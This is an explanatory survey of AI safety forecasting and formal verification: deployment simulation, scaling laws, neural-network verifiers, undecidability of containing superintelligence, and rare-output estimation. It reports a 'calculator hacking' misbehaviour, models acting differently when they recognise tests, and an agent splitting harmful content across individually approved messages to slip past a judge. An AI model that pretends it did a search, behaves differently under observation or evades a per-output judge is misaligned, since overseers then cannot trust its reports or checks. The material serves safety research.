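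OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write another. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared these rates with those after release. For the kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

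The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2.

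The main obstacle is the open-ended environment. So far, the difficulty of copying the conditions in which the model works has caused more trouble than new kinds of request. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of these conditions, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They attribute much of the mismatch to a software difference that they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because the result of a search or a command depends on the state of other computers. In one test on programming work, they had another model imitate the tools' replies, with access to the original code and records of past replies. A model asked to pick out the real run then did no better than chance.

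A model is also less likely to take real conversations for tests, which matters because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. When asked, one model correctly identified at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, but it mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. But a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, and old conversations may not show what a model will do with entirely new tools.

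### Models nobody has trained yet

The hardest forecast is what a model will be able to do before anyone has trained it. Developers can predict one quantity quite well, the average loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. A widely used formula is:

loss ≈ E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Developers fit the constants to smaller models and then extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

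Particular abilities are harder to predict, partly because a small improvement in each step can make a large difference to a long task. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and its mistakes are independent. If its accuracy per step is 90%, it completes the task 0.5% of the time. This rises to 8% at 95% accuracy and 61% at 99%. A forecaster who knew the accuracy of each step could predict this rise, but the average loss covers all kinds of text and doesn't show how accurate the model will be at these steps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases.

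Training is also sensitive to small changes. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made extremely small changes to otherwise identical training runs. Changes early in training reliably caused the runs to diverge, but the effect became much weaker as training went on.

Networks with different weights can behave the same way. Renumbering a network's internal units, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Kwok and colleagues therefore also compared the networks after matching up their units as well as possible. In another test, they blended the weights of two networks and checked whether the blend performed worse than both. If it does, training has led the networks to separate solutions rather than two versions of the same one. They found that small changes could lead to separate solutions, though this doesn't show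 how much the networks' useful abilities would differ.

Rounding can also affect reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers from the model and another adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The two programs often calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In an experiment by Xin and colleagues, a model trained with this mismatch improved at first, but then its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. When they made the two programs agree exactly, the reward rose to 0.843. The experiment compared only one run of each kind, but Thinking Machines Lab had also seen training collapse because of such a mismatch. Either exact agreement or a statistical correction prevented the collapse.

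The main obstacle to predicting a model's particular abilities is the amount of computation required. A training run is as deterministic as any other program if the data, random seed and order of addition are the same, so a full trial run would show what the model can do. But the trial would take as much computation as the real run, and by the end of it the model would already exist. Developers use smaller runs instead, and it is often unclear which of the results will carry over to the full-size model.

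Forecasting is more practical when developers only want to know how further training will change an existing model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a test with 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that training the model on the data will make the behaviour significantly more common. The study's own forecaster performed well above chance without running the model, and its forecasts can help developers decide which data to leave out.

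## Can a large learned system be proved to stay within set limits?

Developers estimate a model's failure rate from a sample, which may miss some failures however careful they are. For a brake controller or a collision-avoidance system, engineers may want a proof that the program stays within a stated limit on every input in a stated set.

Suppose a program receives a number x from 0 to 1 and should never output a negative number. Testing it at x = 0.3 shows only what happens at 0.3. If it passes 3,000 tests at random values of x, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 values chosen the same way. But a program that fails only within an interval a millionth wide would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, and an attacker might still find that interval. A proof that the output is never negative covers every x from 0 to 1, no matter how it is chosen.

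### How can a program prove a limit?

Many neural networks use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves other numbers alone. Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The simplest way to bound y is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible difference is 0 − 0.5 and the highest is 1 − 0, so y is in [−0.5, 1]. This bound is correct, but it doesn't show that y is never negative. The calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. The first term is 0 only when x is 0, and the second is 0.5 only when x is 1, so y can never be −0.5.

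Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5, the second term is 0, so y is between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so y is between 0 and 1. So y is at least 0 in both halves.

We can also avoid the split by using straight lines as bounds. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) never rises above the line x/2, which joins its values at the two ends. So y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. For an upper limit on y, we use the fact that ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below a(x − 0.5), for any slope a from 0 to 1. Choosing a = 0 gives only y ≤ x, but a = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5, which is the exact maximum. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds like these through the network, adjusts them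 to tighten the final result, and splits the problem if that isn't enough.

How the network is written matters too. The formula 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) gives the same y for every x from 0 to 1, and plain interval arithmetic finds its exact range, [0, 0.5], at the first attempt. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes a general result of this kind, that suitable networks can approximate the desired function and still be easy to analyse with interval arithmetic. However, the known construction probably makes these networks exponentially large.

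### Why splitting can take too long

A ReLU is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If we know which ReLUs are active, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can check it quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided most of the splitting by adapting the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. Their program starts from values that may break some of the ReLU rules, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only when repairs aren't working. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network always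 outputs the advisory "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Turning 3-SAT into a network shows why. Let each true-or-false variable be a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for true. For the condition "a or b or not c", we add the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. To force the variables to be 0 or 1, we add ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a, which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The total is never negative, and it can reach 0 exactly when some choice of true and false meets every condition. A fast verifier that could always tell whether the total stays above 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

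NP-completeness is about the hardest cases. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems of 2 to 100 variables in a similar way, and four of the tools settled all of them.

### What can verifiers handle now?

In the main track of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

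| Network | Weights | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice throughout a range of flight situations | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 problems |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 proofs in 18 problems |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples in 200 problems |
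| Indoor-object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025° | 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 problems |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 proofs in 200 problems |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If the permitted changes are small enough, most ReLUs in even a huge network stay active or stay inactive, so few need to be split into separate cases. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they combine numbers in more complicated ways. One tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer problems, but the test's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the test would rarely expose a false proof.

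Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. One such network labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was right and would stay right if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

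Formal methods are still far from proving that a language model stays within set limits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these methods apply only to small networks so far, and that most defences for language models have no provable guarantee. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights.

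An error in the verifier can also produce a false proof. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, though α,β-CROWN gave only one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months mostly by instructing Anthropic's Claude, came second and gave no such answers. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

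Many verifiers treat the network as if it used exact real numbers, but real chips round their results, so a network with a proof that y ≥ 0 might still output −0.0000001. As with language models, the size of the rounding error can depend on the order of the additions. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger claim, such as y ≥ 0.001, and showing separately that rounding can never change y by as much as 0.001.

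### Does the halting problem rule out safe AI?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that containing an AI far more capable than people is impossible in principle, not just computationally demanding. Given any program T and input I, they write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I. A checker that could always tell whether a program will do harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

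The proof is correct, but it needs strong assumptions. The AI must be able to imitate every Turing machine, which takes unlimited memory, and there must be no deadline for the harm. The checker must also stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that allows only what it can prove harmless. Such a checker would sometimes block a harmless program, and it might block so much that the AI becomes useless. If the AI has a fixed memory or a deadline, it is decidable whether it will carry out a particular harmful command, though the calculation may take far too long to finish.

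Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricting the AI to programs that people can verify, because they expect a superintelligence to use a Turing-complete programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Neither feature rules out a proof. People write sorting programs in Turing-complete languages and prove them correct, and a proof can cover every possible sensor reading, as the ACAS Xu proofs do for a range of flight situations. They argue more convincingly that an AI meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be limited to such narrow tasks. That makes a proof much harder to find, for reasons unrelated to the halting problem.

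They also compare containment with busy beavers. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines were still unsettled, and they thought a superintelligence would surely be harder to analyse. The online collaboration has since settled all of these, but hundreds of six-state machines remain, so the comparison is still a reason to expect containment to be difficult.

The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained drew wide press attention when a journal published it in 2021. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't preclude practical work on the safety of future systems. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) goes further and argues that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether traits like being contained are decidable. The theorem covers what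 a program computes, while harm also depends on the world around the program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) again relies partly on Rice's theorem. That part of its argument concerns whether one method can work for all programs, but developers need a proof for only one program.

### Is it enough for a machine to halt?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning its outputs always satisfy some test of human values. They conclude that developers should build AI from parts that already have proofs and make sure it always halts.

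Their earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives a simple construction. Suppose a program, the "judge", takes an input and an output and either approves or rejects the output. We can run the judge on everything the AI produces and replace each rejected output with a default that the judge approves. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever AI it contains, provided that the AI always halts, because otherwise the judge never receives an output to check.

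Melo and colleagues go too far in saying that if an AI always halts, its other properties become decidable. For example, a program could receive a whole number n, run a fixed Turing machine for n steps, and output 1 if the machine has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but knowing whether it ever outputs 1 requires knowing whether the Turing machine ever halts. Their claim holds if the inputs also have a fixed maximum length, as in their example of a network with L-bit inputs, because one could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them.

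They also argue that limited memory doesn't help, because checking any finite computer would require a much bigger one. But the two-copy method needs only about twice the memory, although it may take far too long.

Transformers show the same gap between halting and decidability. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a whole text and either accept or reject it. These networks always finish quickly. The researchers asked whether a given network accepts any text at all, such as a spam message that a filter lets through.

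They proved that this is undecidable by using tiles, as Berger did. The text lists the tiles in a growing triangle, row by row. The network uses each tile's position in the text to find its neighbours and checks that they match. It accepts the text only if the whole triangle is valid and ends with a particular tile, and no algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether such a triangle exists. The answer changes when the inputs or the arithmetic have limits:

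| Length of text | Arithmetic | Does the network accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but at least as hard as every problem in NEXP |
| At most n symbols | Any computable kind | Decidable, and NP-complete if we measure running time against n |

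A network with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any very long text it accepts must contain a stretch that could be removed without changing the result. A program therefore needs to search only texts up to a certain length. Real language models have a fixed number of bits and a maximum text length, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to them. The proofs of undecidability and hardness also use hardmax attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for softmax, the smoother version that most real models use.

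Checking can still take an enormous amount of computation. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any text at all is at least as hard as every problem solvable with exponential memory. No polynomial-time method can therefore decide this for every such transformer, whether or not P equals NP. The difficulty arises because a small transformer can describe a set of texts that a finite-state machine would have to be doubly exponentially larger to recognise.

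### Proofs about parts, and about forever

Proofs about the parts of a system can be combined into a proof about the whole. Suppose one part's output is always between 0 and 0.5, and a second part's output stays below 10 for any input from 0 to 1. If the first part feeds the second, the final output must be below 10, and we can conclude this without analysing the combined program from scratch.

A proof about a single step can show that a system will stay within set limits even if it runs forever. The small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) turns every number from 0 to 1 into a number from 0 to 0.5. If x starts between 0 and 1 and a machine keeps feeding the output back in as the next input, x will therefore never leave that range. However, no method can answer every question about whether a system will ever do something.

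Engineers use the same idea to prove that controllers are safe. In one set of competition problems, the task was to determine whether a system that starts anywhere in a safe region always stays there. α,β-CROWN settled all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Another set involved a drone flying in two dimensions and a quantity that, like energy, should keep falling as the drone approaches its target. The program settled all 80, with 68 proofs. But the drone in these problems was a small neural network trained to approximate a real drone's motion, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

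Not every property carries over from the parts to the whole. An AI agent might send ten messages that the judge approves individually but that together give someone instructions the judge would have rejected. To catch this, the judge would have to examine the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues accept that a guarantee for one output of a language model doesn't cover an agent that runs the model in a loop.

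### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of engineering to much more capable systems. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it breaks it. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety, as the builders of critical infrastructure already do. They also think that systems built this way could compete with AI that has no guarantees.

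Nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI will stay within set limits. The competition's drone is a small-scale example, with a model of the world, a specification and a verifier, but its state has only six numbers. A model that included people's reactions to an AI's advice would be far more complicated, and we would have no proof that the model was right. The proof would not cover any route to harm that the model left out.

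### Proofs based on understanding a network

A verifier may do better if researchers first work out how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this on very small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, one can prove the network's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million.

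A shorter proof could use the explanation that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Checking the first part takes only 64², or about 4,000, comparisons of the attention that each pair of numbers receives. The proof must also bound everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that one can also use such proofs to compare explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

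The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". A trained network's weights contain many small irregularities that no explanation covers. Suppose 100 of them can each change a score by up to 0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction, which gives an error of up to 1. If they were independent and equally likely to push either way, the typical error would be only 0.1. In a network with many layers, the worst-case allowance can grow until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues used transformers that had only one layer and lacked some standard components, and they couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about copying. They suggest that future work might seek guarantees about typical cases instead of worst-case proofs.

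### Estimating very rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) takes this more modest approach by estimating how likely a model is to produce a particular output that is too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. Some of its methods search for inputs that trigger the output, then correct for the bias the search introduces. Others extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. On two small models and eight kinds of text, the search methods had the lower average error.

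Both approaches have weaknesses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that for the rarest outputs, a search often fails to find any input that triggers them, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because it treats parts of the model's internal activity as independent when they aren't.

An estimated failure probability of zero could be dangerous if someone mistook it for a guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier methods can't support rigorous certification because their accuracy isn't guaranteed, and it proposes bounds that do come with a guarantee. But these bounds apply to the probability of failure under stated conditions, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses the prompt.

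### Who can write down the property?

Perhaps the most serious objection to proof-based safety is that the proof is easier than defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues themselves call the main practical difficulty. If the judge is another neural network, the system is guaranteed to meet that network's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

The ACAS Xu networks avoid much of this difficulty because they have only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and engineers can say what the advice should be. But a proof about the advice doesn't show that the sensors work or that the aircraft will turn in time.

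Pictures are harder, because nobody can write a formula for every possible photograph of a car ten metres ahead. One set of competition problems therefore uses a second neural network to generate the pictures from five numbers, including the distance to the car. A verifier can then prove that the estimated distance is about right for every picture in a certain range. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and real roads may look different.

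In one set of verification problems, a small network has to recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers did this for several rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, or find a point where it doesn't. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not match any real sentence.

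Better tools can remove some of the difficulty. Until 2026 the competition's standard format couldn't express a property involving two networks or a sine function, so people sometimes had to build part of the specification into the network. The new format can compare networks and express nonlinear formulas. This helps people who can already write what they want to prove as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "never manipulates the user".

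For now, the most useful proofs about large language models may be about the ordinary software around them. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a short program that rejects any payment that would take the total above £500. Engineers could prove that the agent never spends more than £500 through this program without knowing anything about the model's billions of weights, because the proof covers every request the model could make. The proof wouldn't cover payments that the agent persuades its user to make by hand.
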